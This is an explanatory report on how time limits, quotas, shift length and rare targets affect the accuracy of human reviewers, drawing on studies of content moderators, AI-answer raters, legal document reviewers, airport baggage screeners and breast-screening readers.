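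The figures for TikTok in the United States are allegations from lawsuits. Frazier, a moderator who sued in December 2021, said that moderators had at most 25 seconds per video and watched three to ten at once, according to Courthouse News. If ten videos share 25 seconds, each gets 2.5 seconds of attention. Two other moderators, Reece Young and Ashley Velez, gave the same limit a few months later, according to WVTF's *Former TikTok moderators sue over emotional toll of extremely disturbing videos* (2022). The revised version of their suit, Joseph Saveri Law Firm's *Second Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2022), gives a stricter limit of 15 seconds, but the lawyers took that figure from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism article about Colombia, so it is not independent confirmation.

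Gebrekidan (2026) interviewed 11 TikTok workers in London for *Unveiling*, with the support of their union. The workers described a target of 1,000 videos a day, which later became 172 an hour. At that rate, 1,000 videos take less than six hours, so the new target may have raised the workload or just restated it for the hours that moderators spend reviewing.

| Moderators | Items | Time per item | Required accuracy | Source |
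|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, Dublin, from 2017 | 600–800 a shift | 30–60 s | – | Barrett |
| Facebook, Phoenix, 2019 | up to 400 a day | under 30 s | 95% | Newton |
| TikTok, United States, 2021–22 | – | at most 25 s | over 80% | WVTF |
| TikTok, Bogotá, 2022 | 900–1,000 a day | about 15 s | – | Bureau of Investigative Journalism |
| TikTok, London, before August 2025 | 1,000 a day, later 172 an hour | 21 s at the hourly rate | over 90% | Gebrekidan |

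These may not be typical workloads. Barrett reports that 15,000 moderators covered Facebook and Instagram, and users and AI systems flagged more than three million items a day on Facebook alone. If the moderators worked five days a week and three million items a day were each reviewed once, each moderator would review about 280 per shift, far fewer than Gray's 600 to 800. Item counts are also hard to compare without knowing how long the items are. One moderator in Bogotá, who reviewed videos of up to a minute, had a target of only 200 to 250 per shift.

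UNI Global Union's *The People Behind the Screens* draws on a 2025 survey of 206 moderators and more than forty interviews. Many interviewees said productivity bonuses made up as much as half of their pay. A moderator in Tunisia said daily targets had more than doubled in a year, and that moderators had to watch videos at double or triple speed to keep up. Some moderators had a tool that blurs disturbing images but seldom used it, because they had to see the details and removing the blur hurt their performance scores. The union is campaigning for better conditions and has reason to stress the worst cases, but journalists who interviewed moderators independently heard similar accounts.

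Moderators may not spend all of this short time looking at the content. Claudia, a moderator in Bogotá, told the Bureau that when videos of people eating live animals came up, she covered her screen and waited ten seconds. A log of viewing time would have counted those seconds as review. In London, moderators may spend a minute checking the guidelines to decide which rule applies. At 172 videos an hour, that is almost the time for three videos.

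AI now does more of the moderation work, which may leave people with the harder posts and the same quota. In June 2026, Meta said that AI did 50% of its content review and that it wanted to reach 90% by the end of the year (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*).

### Why a high accuracy score can hide serious misses

Facebook measured moderators' accuracy by whether an auditor agreed with them. At a contractor's site in Phoenix, it randomly selected 50 or 60 of the roughly 1,500 decisions each moderator made in a week. Another of the contractor's employees reviewed them, and Facebook's staff then checked some of those reviews. The Phoenix site usually scored in the high 80s or low 90s, below its 95% target.

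The accuracy score measured whether moderators agreed with an auditor, not whether they were right. Miguel told Newton that if he and the auditor both allowed an obvious heroin sale, the contractor counted as correct. "This number is fake," he said. An auditor who misunderstands a rule the same way as the moderator, or is just as rushed, will make some of the same mistakes, which raises the score. Moderators also lost accuracy when they removed the right post but gave the wrong reason, so the score mixed minor errors with serious ones.

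Rare errors hardly affect such a score. Suppose one post in 500 is a genuine suicide threat, and a moderator misses every threat but judges everything else correctly. That moderator is 99.8% accurate. A week's 1,500 posts would contain about three threats, and a random audit of 55 posts would include none of them in about 89% of weeks. If an audit included one threat and the auditor recognised it, the moderator would still score 98.2%.

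An audit of 55 posts is too small to judge a moderator fairly from week to week. To reach 95% agreement, a moderator can disagree with the auditor on at most two posts. A moderator who agrees with the auditor 96% of the time on average would miss that target in about 38% of weeks by chance, while one who agrees only 92% of the time would meet it in about 17%.

In London, moderators whose scores fall below 90% at least three times in a row can lose their jobs. In UNI Global Union's *Content moderators launch first-ever global alliance*, the former Meta moderator Michał Szmagaj recalls colleagues who cried before work because they feared they could lose their contract or bonus after another audit. These penalties give moderators a strong reason to predict what the auditor will say, which is only partly the same as finding harmful posts. Auditors could learn more about serious misses by checking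 a larger share of posts in the most dangerous categories or using seeded items.

### What the platforms' records could show

In November 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, wrote that moderators made the wrong decision in more than one case in ten. Barrett calculates that this would mean 300,000 mistakes a day, and argues that the heavy workload and complex decisions naturally lead to errors. He may be right, but an overall error rate doesn't show how many mistakes moderators would have avoided with more time. Facebook changed or clarified its rules almost daily, and moderators often disagreed about how to apply them.

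The companies' published figures don't show how quotas affect the quality of moderators' work either. TikTok removed more than 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026, over 97% of them with automated detection (Elton, 2026, *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*). That count leaves out the harmful videos that moderators approved. Facebook has published estimates of how often users see content that breaks its rules, but these include both posts that moderators wrongly approved and posts that no moderator reviewed.

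The platforms probably hold most of the data needed to measure how time per item affects moderators' accuracy. Young and Velez alleged that TikTok's software tracks everything moderators do while logged in, and that TikTok sends each reported video to two moderators. A platform with such records could compare the time a moderator spent on each post against the results of later audits and appeals, and against the other moderator's decision. The comparison would have to account for moderators spending longer on difficult posts.

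A sudden change in targets would test the effect of pace more reliably than a comparison of busy and quiet shifts, which would confuse the effect of pace with that of skill. A moderator in Portugal told UNI Global Union that some workers, especially in the evening, handled three or four times as much content as others, and that managers said they put the good workers on evenings.

According to Barrett, users uploaded some of the worst images hundreds or even thousands of times, so a platform could also compare how moderators working at different speeds judged the same image the first time each of them saw it. This comparison would mostly cover images that are easy to recognise as harmful. The most convincing study would randomly assign moderators different targets for a few weeks, then have experts without a quota judge a sample of their decisions.

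### Task timers and piece rates

Annotators who rate chatbot answers usually have more time than moderators, but they may have to check facts. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) reproduces a Guardian article from September 2025 about people who rate the answers of Google's AI. One rater, who worked for the contractor GlobalLogic, had 30 minutes per task when she started in 2024. About six months later, she had 15 minutes to read, fact-check and rate roughly 500 words per response, sometimes more. At 250 words a minute, reading a single response takes two minutes, so the time left for checking and rating fell from 28 minutes to 13. For a response with ten factual claims, that would be 78 seconds per claim instead of 168.

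Some raters have had far less time. Popular Science's *Google's AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and 'scared'* cites Bloomberg's finding that people who rated Google's earlier chatbot, Bard, sometimes had as little as three minutes. Their tasks included comparing the chatbot's sentences with sources, and Google warned in its instructions that the sentences might misrepresent those sources.

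Ten raters told the Guardian that their deadlines were getting tighter and that they felt they were putting out a product that was not safe for users. These raters are a small part of a large workforce. The Nation (2025) quotes an estimate that up to 12,000 people work on Google's AI through seven to ten contractors. Reports from 2026 suggest that such pressure is still common in the industry. Participants in consultations for *Engineered precarities* (2026), a report from the German development agency GIZ, described little tolerance for mistakes, requirements for both volume and accuracy, and intrusive monitoring, sometimes by live video.

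GlobalLogic paid its raters by the hour. Its more specialised "super raters" initially earned $28 to $32 an hour, while later hires brought in through other contractors earned $18 to $22, according to Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise*. Hourly workers earn nothing extra by finishing early, but a timer can still make them hurry.

Under a piece rate, workers earn a fixed amount per item, so they earn more per hour by working faster. IHRB's *Content moderation is a new factory floor of exploitation* reports labelling jobs that pay as little as $1.77 per task. At ten minutes per task, that is $10.62 an hour, and at five minutes it is $21.24. Even if the client refuses to pay for poor labels, a worker who halves the time per task earns more per hour unless the client rejects at least half of the work. A client who checks only a few labels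 is unlikely to reject that much.

Experiments suggest that paying more per item mostly gets more items done. In *Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"* (2009), Mason and Watts asked 611 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to put sets of traffic-camera pictures in chronological order. Participants received nothing, or 1, 5 or 10 cents per set. Those who were paid more sorted more sets, but not more accurately. In a second experiment, with word puzzles, participants did better work for less money when they were paid per completed puzzle instead of per word found.

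*Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (Ho, Slivkins and colleagues, 2015) tested bonuses for good work on the same marketplace. The bonuses improved quality only when they were large enough and people could do the task better by trying harder. This fits the levelling-off of the speed–accuracy curve. Neither study imposed a time limit, so their results show how people respond to payment, not what happens when a client halves the time allowed.

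### Combining many fast judgments

A client can also accept that fast labels contain errors and combine labels from several people. Krishna, Hata and colleagues (2016), in *Embracing Error to Enable Rapid Crowdsourcing*, showed participants a stream of images, each for a tenth of a second, and asked them to press a key when they saw, for example, a dog. People pressed the key after several more images had passed, so the researchers used a statistical model of reaction times to estimate which image had prompted each keypress, and combined the results from several people.

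Each participant also saw the images in a different random order, so the mistaken keypresses just after each dog fell on different images for different people and largely cancelled out. The method was often about ten times as fast as conventional labelling by majority vote, and also worked for tasks such as judging the sentiment of a text.

If n people judge an item independently and each is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

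P = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where n is odd, the sum runs over every k greater than n/2, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n.

| Chance that one person is right | Majority of 5 | Majority of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 84% | 95% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 16% | 5% |

Combining judgments by majority vote therefore makes the results worse on items that most hurried people get wrong. The average over all items can hide this, because the vote improves results on easy items while making subtle errors even less likely to be noticed.

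An organisation could instead stop an item whenever any one reviewer objects. If each of five hurried reviewers independently catches 30% of errors, together they catch 83%. But if each also wrongly stops 5% of correct items, together they stop 23% of them, and somebody has to review those again.

All these calculations assume that errors are independent and that several people judge each item. Moderators who apply the same unclear rule, or annotators who see the same misleading AI explanation, tend to make the same mistakes. Having several people judge each item also uses up some of the time that fast judgments save. Five raters with three minutes each take as much labour as one with fifteen, but only the single rater has time to check a chatbot's false claim if checking it takes ten minutes.

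## Does faster legal document review miss more relevant documents?

Faster review does not clearly make people miss more relevant documents, at least when the documents are short and relevance is easy to judge. In the most detailed experiment, people limited to 15 seconds per document found about as many relevant ones as they did with 60 seconds, but they marked more irrelevant ones as relevant. The participants were mostly students reading news articles, though, and the main studies of legal documents let reviewers set their own pace.

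In a US lawsuit, each side must hand over documents relevant to the other side's requests. This stage is called discovery, or e-discovery when the documents are electronic. Reviewers, often lawyers on temporary contracts, read emails and files and mark each one as relevant or not. They also look for privileged documents, such as confidential legal advice, which their client may withhold. Their speed is usually measured in documents per hour. Volunteers in a 2008 research exercise averaged 21.5 an hour, or 2.8 minutes each (Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot, 2010, *Document Categorization in Legal Electronic Discovery*).

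Recall is the share of relevant documents that a review finds, or the catch rate for relevant documents. Precision is the share of documents marked relevant that are relevant. If 100 of 1,000 documents are relevant and a reviewer marks 90, of which 60 are relevant, recall is 60% (60 of 100) and precision is 67% (60 of 90). Courts may penalise a party for obviously low recall, while low precision usually has milder consequences.

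### How often reviewers disagree

Many lawyers assumed that having a person read every document was the most reliable method. In 1985, Blair and Maron studied a legal team that searched about 40,000 documents concerning a train accident. The team believed it had found at least 75% of the relevant documents but had found about 20%. This result showed that people can badly overestimate the share of relevant documents they have found, but it didn't measure how well they read, because the team used keyword searches.

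Roitblat and colleagues compared repeated reviews of the same documents. Verizon had paid $13.6 million for 225 attorneys to review 1.6 million documents for a government investigation of its purchase of MCI. *Computer Assisted Document Categorization in eDiscovery* (2010), a post by Roitblat's company, OrcaTec, describes them as contract attorneys. About two years later, two teams of five experienced reviewers each judged the same random sample of 5,000 documents without knowing the original decisions.

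The two teams agreed on 70% of the documents. Because most documents were irrelevant, they would have agreed on 61% even if they had marked documents at random in the same proportions. Of the 488 documents that the original attorneys had marked relevant, one team marked 49% relevant and the other 54%, while 28% were not marked relevant by either team.

Barnett and Godjevac also found low agreement among teams that reviewed the same legal documents, and no team was clearly better than the others. Some of this disagreement reflects different views of what is relevant, but reviewers also contradict themselves. Scholer, Turpin and Sanderson (2011) found that the relevance judgments researchers use to test search engines were highly inconsistent, including different judgments of duplicate documents.

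This disagreement makes it hard to say how many documents a reviewer has missed. In *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient*, Grossman and Cormack (2011) calculated recall for the two Verizon teams against two standards. One team's recall was 49% when measured against the original attorneys' decisions. It was 77% against a standard that used the two teams' decision where they agreed and, where they didn't, the decision of a senior Verizon lawyer who was also one of the study's authors. The second standard inflates both teams' recall because it treats any document they both missed as irrelevant. The difference of 28 percentage points between the standards is far larger than any effect of speed in the studies below.

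### What professional reviewers missed

Grossman and Cormack then used data from the 2009 Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a US government research programme that tests search methods. Teams had to find relevant documents among 836,165 emails and attachments from the energy company Enron. Law students or professional reviewers judged a sample of about 7,000 documents for each request, and a senior lawyer ruled on the decisions that the teams disputed. Grossman and Cormack used those rulings to estimate how well the reviewers would have done on the whole collection, and compared the reviewers with two teams that used software to choose which documents to read.

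| Request | Reviewers | Recall, reviewers | Recall, software-assisted team | Precision, reviewers | Precision, software-assisted team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepay transactions | Law students | 75.6% | 77.8% | 5.0% | 91.2% |
| Transactions under an accounting rule | Law students | 79.9% | 67.3% | 26.7% | 88.4% |
| Financial forecasts | Professionals | 25.2% | 86.5% | 12.5% | 69.2% |
| Destruction of documents | Professionals | 36.9% | 76.2% | 25.5% | 84.4% |
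| Football and gambling | Professionals | 79.0% | 76.1% | 89.0% | 90.7% |

The reviewers' average recall was 59%, compared with 77% for the software-assisted teams, but with only five requests this difference was not statistically significant. The difference in precision was much larger and was significant. Grossman and Cormack chose the two teams from eleven because those teams seemed most likely to beat manual review, and Cormack had worked on one of them. The results therefore show that good software-assisted review can do better than people who read everything, but they don't show that it usually does.

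The two researchers also examined 211 relevant documents that professional reviewers had missed. They judged 65% of them relevant on any reasonable reading, including an email from someone who planned to be "shredding" until 11 a.m. Another 31% were relevant under the senior lawyer's guidelines, and only 4% were debatable. That 4% is probably too low, because the researchers looked only at documents the senior lawyer had already ruled relevant. Still, many of the misses were plain mistakes, which haste, tiredness or pressing the wrong key could have caused. The study did not compare reviewers working at different speeds.

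### Fast and slow reviewers

Wang and Soergel (2010), in *A user study of relevance judgments for E-discovery*, asked four law students and four library science students to judge the relevance of documents from the TREC collections. The two groups had about the same average speed, but individual speeds varied widely. Wang (2011) reports in *Accuracy, Agreement, Speed, and Perceived Difficulty of Users' Relevance Judgments for E-Discovery* that each student judged 100 documents for each of four requests, at speeds from 13 to 83 documents an hour. Both groups had an average recall of 65%. The law students judged 88% of irrelevant documents correctly and the library science students 82%.

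Wang found no reliable link between speed and accuracy. Across all 32 combinations of student and request, the correlation was 0.39, so faster work was slightly more accurate. But one request came with a list of key terms and included no documents on which TREC had reversed its first decision. Most students judged its documents faster and more accurately than the others, which would produce a positive correlation even if hurrying did harm. The correlation was −0.50 within one request, 0.80 within another and about zero within the other two. With only eight people per request, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.7 when the measured one is zero. The students also chose their own pace, so this is weak evidence about the effect of hurrying.

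Wang advises against using speed to judge the quality of reviewers' work. (One sentence in the paper's conclusion says there was a correlation, but the results and this advice make clear that a "not" is missing.) The time a reviewer spends on a particular document may be more useful, because the students took longer over documents they called difficult and were less accurate on them. Smucker and Jethani (2012), in *Time to judge relevance as an indicator of assessor error*, considered using judging time to identify likely errors, and Wang suggests that managers recheck more of the documents that took reviewers a long time.

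### What happens under a time limit

Rahbariasl (2018), in *The Effects of Time Constraints and Document Excerpts on Relevance Assessing Behavior*, tested time limits on 48 people, nearly all students. Each participant judged the relevance of 120 New York Times articles on six topics, such as bear attacks and railway accidents. Half of the articles were relevant. Every participant worked under limits of 15, 30 and 60 seconds per article. When time ran out, the article disappeared and the participant had to decide.

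| Time limit | Average time used | Relevant articles found | Irrelevant articles wrongly marked | Sensitivity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 s | 9.0 s | 68% | 30% | 1.12 | 70% |
| 30 s | 12.3 s | 64% | 26% | 1.19 | 70% |
| 60 s | 17.0 s | 64% | 23% | 1.29 | 72% |

The differences in accuracy and in relevant articles found were not statistically significant. Participants made 960 judgments of relevant articles under each limit, so a large rise in misses would probably have been visible. The increase in irrelevant articles marked relevant was significant (P < .001). Under the tightest limit, participants were more willing to call an article relevant, and probably a little worse at telling relevant articles from irrelevant ones. Rahbariasl describes them as generally leaning towards "relevant", but the thesis omits the minus sign from the usual threshold formula. With the sign restored,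 they leaned slightly towards "not relevant", and less so when hurried.

Hurried chip inspectors and patent examiners instead tended to let items through. In the document review, both answers took one click, so neither saved time. Faster reviewers also marked more documents as relevant in an earlier comparison by Smucker and Jethani, which Rahbariasl summarises. Online workers took 14.8 seconds per document and laboratory participants took 27.2. The online workers found more of the relevant documents (75% against 66%) but also wrongly marked more of the irrelevant ones as relevant (17% against 7%). But only 30% of the online workers passed the qualifying test, so the two groups may have differed in ability.

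Accuracy was similar under all three limits partly because the test used an even mix of relevant and irrelevant articles. In the Verizon review, only about 10% of documents were relevant. With that mix, the error rates in the table would give an accuracy of about 70% under the 15-second limit and 76% under the 60-second limit. Marking irrelevant documents as relevant would lower accuracy more, because irrelevant documents would outnumber relevant ones nine to one.

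Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues (2016), in *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments*, compared paid online workers who had various time limits with workers who had none. The limits improved overall agreement with editors' judgments, and the best results came with 25 to 30 seconds per document. A visible deadline may have kept distracted workers on the task, but that would not justify tighter deadlines for lawyers who are already concentrating.

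### Why a limit may do little harm

A time limit does little harm if reviewers seldom need all the time it allows. Rahbariasl's participants took an average of 17 seconds when they had 60. They ran out of time in 2% of judgments with the 60-second limit and 18% with the 15-second limit. The experiment therefore mostly compared about 9 seconds of reading with about 17. If a headline and a few sentences reveal the topic, accuracy may have levelled off by about 9 seconds.

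Reviewers may also spend much of their time finding the right passage. When participants saw a single paragraph picked by software, they took 10.6 seconds instead of 14.9 and found slightly more of the relevant articles. But Rahbariasl had trained the software on the official answers, so a law firm could not expect excerpts as good.

Clear criteria help too. Wang's students judged 43 documents an hour on the request with the list of key terms, compared with 24 to 27 on the others. They made many correct decisions without feeling that they fully understood the documents. A list of terms would help less with privilege, where a reviewer may have to work out who the correspondents are and whether one of them was giving legal advice.

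Legal collections also contain some documents that take much longer to review than the rest. Wang's students averaged about two minutes per document, but 42 of the 400 documents took at least one student more than ten minutes, and most of those 42 were long. A two-minute limit would hardly affect short emails, but it would stop reviewers before they finished long documents, where a relevant passage is easier to overlook. A quota based on average time per document would let reviewers use time saved on short documents to read long ones, but only if the batch contained enough short ones.

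### Checking documents that software has selected

One of the software-assisted teams in Grossman and Cormack's study first searched for and judged about 12,500 documents at 22 seconds each, and used those decisions to train software that ranked the rest. The team then judged about 50,000 of the highest-ranked documents at three seconds each, using one keystroke per document. By then its members knew the subject well, and the software was showing them the documents most likely to be relevant. Their recall on four requests was between 67% and 87%. They did not review the same documents more slowly for comparison, so these results do not show that three seconds was enough to avoid misses.

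None of these experiments tested lawyers who were checking an AI system's relevance decisions. Reviewers might look less carefully at a document because the AI has labeled it "not relevant", as radiologists seem to have done with mammograms when an AI system gave no alert.

The recall a reviewer can achieve also depends on which documents the system passes on. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 documents are relevant, and an AI system marks 900 as relevant, 800 of them correctly. A lawyer who checks only those 900 can remove the 100 wrong ones, but recall cannot rise above 80%, however long the lawyer spends. If rushing makes the lawyer discard 80 of the 800 relevant documents, recall falls to 72%.

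Someone has to check the documents the system rejected to learn about the other 200 relevant ones. A random sample of 500 rejected documents would contain about 11 relevant ones. A reader as accurate as Wang's law students would find about 7 of them and wrongly mark about 59 other documents as relevant. The firm would then estimate that 13% of the rejected documents were relevant, when the true figure is 2.2%. Wrongly marking documents as relevant, the error that increased under Rahbariasl's time limits, can therefore make the estimate far too high unless someone rechecks the marked documents more carefully.

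## Does detection fall as a review shift goes on?

In laboratory tests where people watch for rare, brief signals, detection usually falls within half an hour. Professional reviewers who can take as long as they like on each item mostly keep finding about as much as they did at the start, though they speed up and stop fewer items. At airports, the clearest declines occurred when screeners had to work quickly.

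Psychologists use the term vigilance decrement for when a person watching for rare events detects fewer of them, or detects them more slowly, as time goes on. This is a separate problem from having too little time per item, because a reviewer with a comfortable minute for every decision could still do worse on the two-hundredth than on the tenth.

### Mackworth's clock and the event rate

In 1943 the British air force commissioned the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why its radar operators were missing German submarines. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes the test he designed. Observers watched a pointer move like a clock hand around a plain white background and had to report its occasional double jumps. Over a two-hour watch, their accuracy dropped steeply in the first 30 minutes and more slowly after that. Mackworth published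 the result in 1948 and recommended limiting such work to half an hour at a time.

*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reports that he could reduce or remove the decline with a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance, but that urging people to pay special attention had no effect.

In 1979 Raja Parasuraman studied which tasks make people less able to tell signals from other sounds as time passes. He played sounds to listeners either 15 or 30 times a minute. Some listened for a tone hidden in a burst of noise. Others heard a tone every time and had to notice when it was slightly louder than usual, so they had to remember the normal loudness. In all four conditions, listeners reported fewer signals and raised fewer false alarms as the session went on. Their ability to tell signals from other sounds fell only when they had to rely on memory and the sounds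 came at the faster rate.

This suggests that a moderator who applies rules from memory to a fast stream of posts is at more risk than someone who slowly compares an AI summary with the source document. But the pattern is less consistent than Parasuraman thought. See and colleagues combined 42 later studies in 1995 and found that sensitivity had fallen in most of the 138 conditions, including many with slow event rates or no need to remember a standard. The event rate still mattered greatly when people compared simple sights or sounds with a remembered standard. For those tasks, the predicted loss of sensitivity was near zero at the slowest rates and large at the fastest.

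### Tired, bored or more cautious?

According to resource theory, sustained attention uses up a limited mental supply, so detection should fall faster when the work is demanding. Underload theory attributes the decline to monotony, which lets the mind wander. The event-rate findings favour resource theory, since a faster stream gives people more to do and often makes the decline worse. A third explanation is that people expect too many signals at first and become less willing to report one as they learn how rare signals are. Klein and Feltmate doubt that one explanation will cover all the results, and think several causes often operate at once.

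Researchers also disagree about what changes during the watch. In 1963 Broadbent and Gregory concluded that observers had become less willing to report a signal, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor concluded that observers had become less able to distinguish signals from non-signals. The dispute has lasted partly because people in these tests raise so few false alarms that the two changes are hard to tell apart.

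Suppose a person's true sensitivity stays at 4 while their threshold for rejecting an item rises enough to lower their catch rate from 90% to 80%. Their false rejection rate then falls from 0.33% to 0.08%, but in a test with 100 correct items they will probably make no false rejections in either period. The sensitivity formula cannot use a rate of zero, so researchers often substitute half an error, or 0.5%. The calculated sensitivity then falls from 3.9 to 3.4, although the person's true sensitivity has not changed.

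Thomson and colleagues showed this problem with people who watched for the names of four-legged animals. Most of the other words named everyday objects, which nobody was likely to confuse with an animal. For one group, the researchers added a few names of animals without four legs, which were easier to mistake for targets. Sensitivity appeared to fall when they calculated it from all the words, but when they compared only the two kinds of animal, sensitivity held steady and the threshold rose.

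Critics replied that Thomson and colleagues had ignored much of the earlier research, and Klein and Feltmate think rejecting sensitivity loss altogether is unwarranted. Newer analyses also measure lapses separately, when a person stops responding to the task at all. Hemmerich and colleagues describe one analysis that found a higher threshold, lower sensitivity and more lapses, but in later studies using the same approach, only the higher threshold and the increase in lapses were reliable.

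### Airport baggage screeners

European rules limit airport screeners to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray inspection, after which they take a 10-minute break or move to another task. Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, writes that the limit probably comes from laboratory vigilance research rather than studies of baggage. Researchers can test the limit in the field because many airports project pictures of weapons onto a small share of real bag images and record whether the screener notices.

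Meuter and Lacherez (2016) analysed these records from one airport, for sessions of up to 30 minutes. *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) reports that the catch rate held steady when screeners inspected images slowly. When they inspected more than 5.4 images a minute, it fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30, so the share they missed roughly doubled. Buser's thesis gives the decline as 2 percentage points, which matches the figure at 20 minutes. The airport's system did not record false alarms, so the decline may reflect a higher threshold for flagging images rather than a loss of sensitivity.

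In a 2020 experiment, Buser and two colleagues found no such loss over an hour. They asked 71 professional screeners to inspect bag images in a laboratory. One group took a 10-minute break after every 20 minutes, and the other worked for 60 minutes without stopping. Each screener did the test twice, once with prohibited items in half of the bags and once with them in an eighth of the bags.

Sensitivity did not fall in either group and rose slightly after the first 20 minutes. When prohibited items were less common, the screeners wrongly stopped fewer bags as the session went on, which suggests that they needed stronger evidence to stop a bag. The breaks made no difference to accuracy, but the group without them reported more distress. The result is encouraging for longer sessions, but real weapons are far rarer than one bag in eight, and the screeners knew that missing a weapon in the laboratory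 would not hurt anyone.

Buser and colleagues then followed screeners at an international airport for 18 weeks. They let 22 screeners work for up to 60 minutes at a time, while 19 others kept to about 20 minutes. Sessions in the first group averaged 35 minutes. The researchers report that this group's catch rate fell over a session only when screeners had unusually many images per minute. But the published coefficient for this effect has the opposite sign, so either the coefficient or the description is wrong. The screeners averaged roughly seven images a minute, which is above the 5.4 that Meuter and Lacherez classed as high, so 5.4 is not a general limit.

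The largest study, *Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments* (Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2024), found that detection fell very slightly as a session went on. It analysed 642,035 fictional items shown to 1,482 screeners over two years, in sessions of up to 25 minutes. The decline was steeper at high workloads. By the study's model, a screener who finds 90% of the items would find about 89.8% after one standard deviation more time on the task. Differences between individual screeners were much larger.

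### English breast screening

In English breast screening, two qualified readers examine each woman's mammograms and decide whether to recall her for further tests. They work in batches. If both read a batch in the same order and tire towards the end, the last cases get two tired readers. If one reads in reverse order, cases at either end of the batch come early for one reader, and those in the middle come midway for both.

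*Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016) reports a randomised trial of this idea with 360 readers at 46 centres and 1,194,147 women. Readers found cancer in 0.88% of women when they worked in opposite orders and 0.87% when they worked in the same order. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.02 to 0.04 percentage points. The researchers had hoped for one extra cancer per 2,000 women, or 0.05 percentage points, so a benefit of that size is unlikely.

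The trial had some weaknesses as a test of fatigue. The median batch contained only 35 women, and reading a batch of 40 takes 20 to 30 minutes. At 30 of the centres, the second reader could find out the first reader's decision, although the result was the same at the 16 centres that kept it hidden. Readers also did not follow the planned order or procedure for 13% of women in the opposite-order group.

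Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, used the same trial's records to study longer sessions. They counted how many cases a reader had examined since their last gap of at least 20 minutes between decisions, and tracked performance up to the 200th case. Three years of follow-up revealed cancers that the readers might have missed.

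| Cases since the last break | Women recalled for tests | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 4.66% | 73.7 s |
| 100th | 3.69% | 60.6 s |
| 200th | 3.24% | 55.1 s |

The readers became faster and recalled fewer healthy women, while the share of cancers they found did not change significantly. The pattern was the same whichever end of the batch they started from, so it was not caused by harder cases coming first. It also held when the researchers compared only sessions above a given length.

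Their estimate is still consistent with a small decline. The odds of detecting a cancer changed by a factor of 0.998 for every five additional cases, with a confidence interval from 0.994 to 1.0008. Over 100 cases, that makes the odds about 4% lower, with a plausible range from 11% lower to 2% higher. A Norwegian study of 148 radiologists and 610,104 women found a statistically significant drop of about 5% in detected cancers over the first 100 cases, along with a 19% drop in false recalls. The two countries' results may therefore be more similar than they seem when one is described as a decline and the other as no decline.

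### Why professionals may hold up better

A radar signal or a double jump of the clock hand is brief, so an observer who looks away can miss it. A mammogram stays on the screen, so a reader whose attention drifts for ten seconds can look again. When items wait for the reviewer, a lapse in attention slows the work, but it can lead to a missed error only if the reviewer approves the item without looking again.

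Breast-screening readers can also choose when to rest, and may care more about finding a cancer than volunteers care about a clock hand. But their choice of breaks makes the results harder to interpret. If readers stop when they feel their concentration slipping, those still working late in a long session are mostly the ones who still feel fresh. The same applies to the airport screeners, who could end a session early if they were tired. These studies are therefore better evidence of how well people do when they can stop than of what would happen if an employer made them continue.

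Changes in threshold may matter less in breast screening than elsewhere. Readers in England recall women with only slight signs of cancer, so if they begin to require somewhat stronger signs, most of the women they no longer recall are healthy. A reviewer who already stops only obvious errors has less room to raise the threshold without missing more errors.

Baggage screeners seem to respond to long sessions and heavy workloads partly by working faster and passing more bags. This fits Rubinstein's 2020 theory that searchers change how they work to save effort before they run out of it. A quota makes that response more likely and leaves reviewers less freedom to pause or look again. The breast-screening results are therefore poor evidence that moderators with 20 seconds per post can work for hours without missing more.

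Field evidence is also scarce. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found 608 studies of the vigilance decrement in a medical database, but knew of only four earlier studies of it in real work. Two of the four concerned radar, and one of those found no decline among 16 operators.

### When errors are rare

Reviewers may miss more errors because they seldom encounter any, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) summarises the 2005 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues that established it. Searchers missed 7% of targets when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% of displays did.

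Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe a model that explains how this happens. A searcher examines one part of an image after another, decides whether each contains a target, and eventually stops searching. When targets are rare, the searcher stops sooner and requires stronger evidence before reporting one. Stopping sooner reduces the time spent on each item, even without a quota.

Mind-wandering may also contribute. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people with targets in either 10% or 50% of displays, and they attribute most misses of rare targets to mind-wandering. If they are right, a reviewer could spend plenty of time on an item and still miss an error because the reviewer was thinking about something else.

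Researchers have found the low-prevalence effect in radiologists and US airport screeners as well as in untrained volunteers, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026). In cancer screening and airport checks, far fewer than 1% of items contain what people are looking for, as Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) note in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*.

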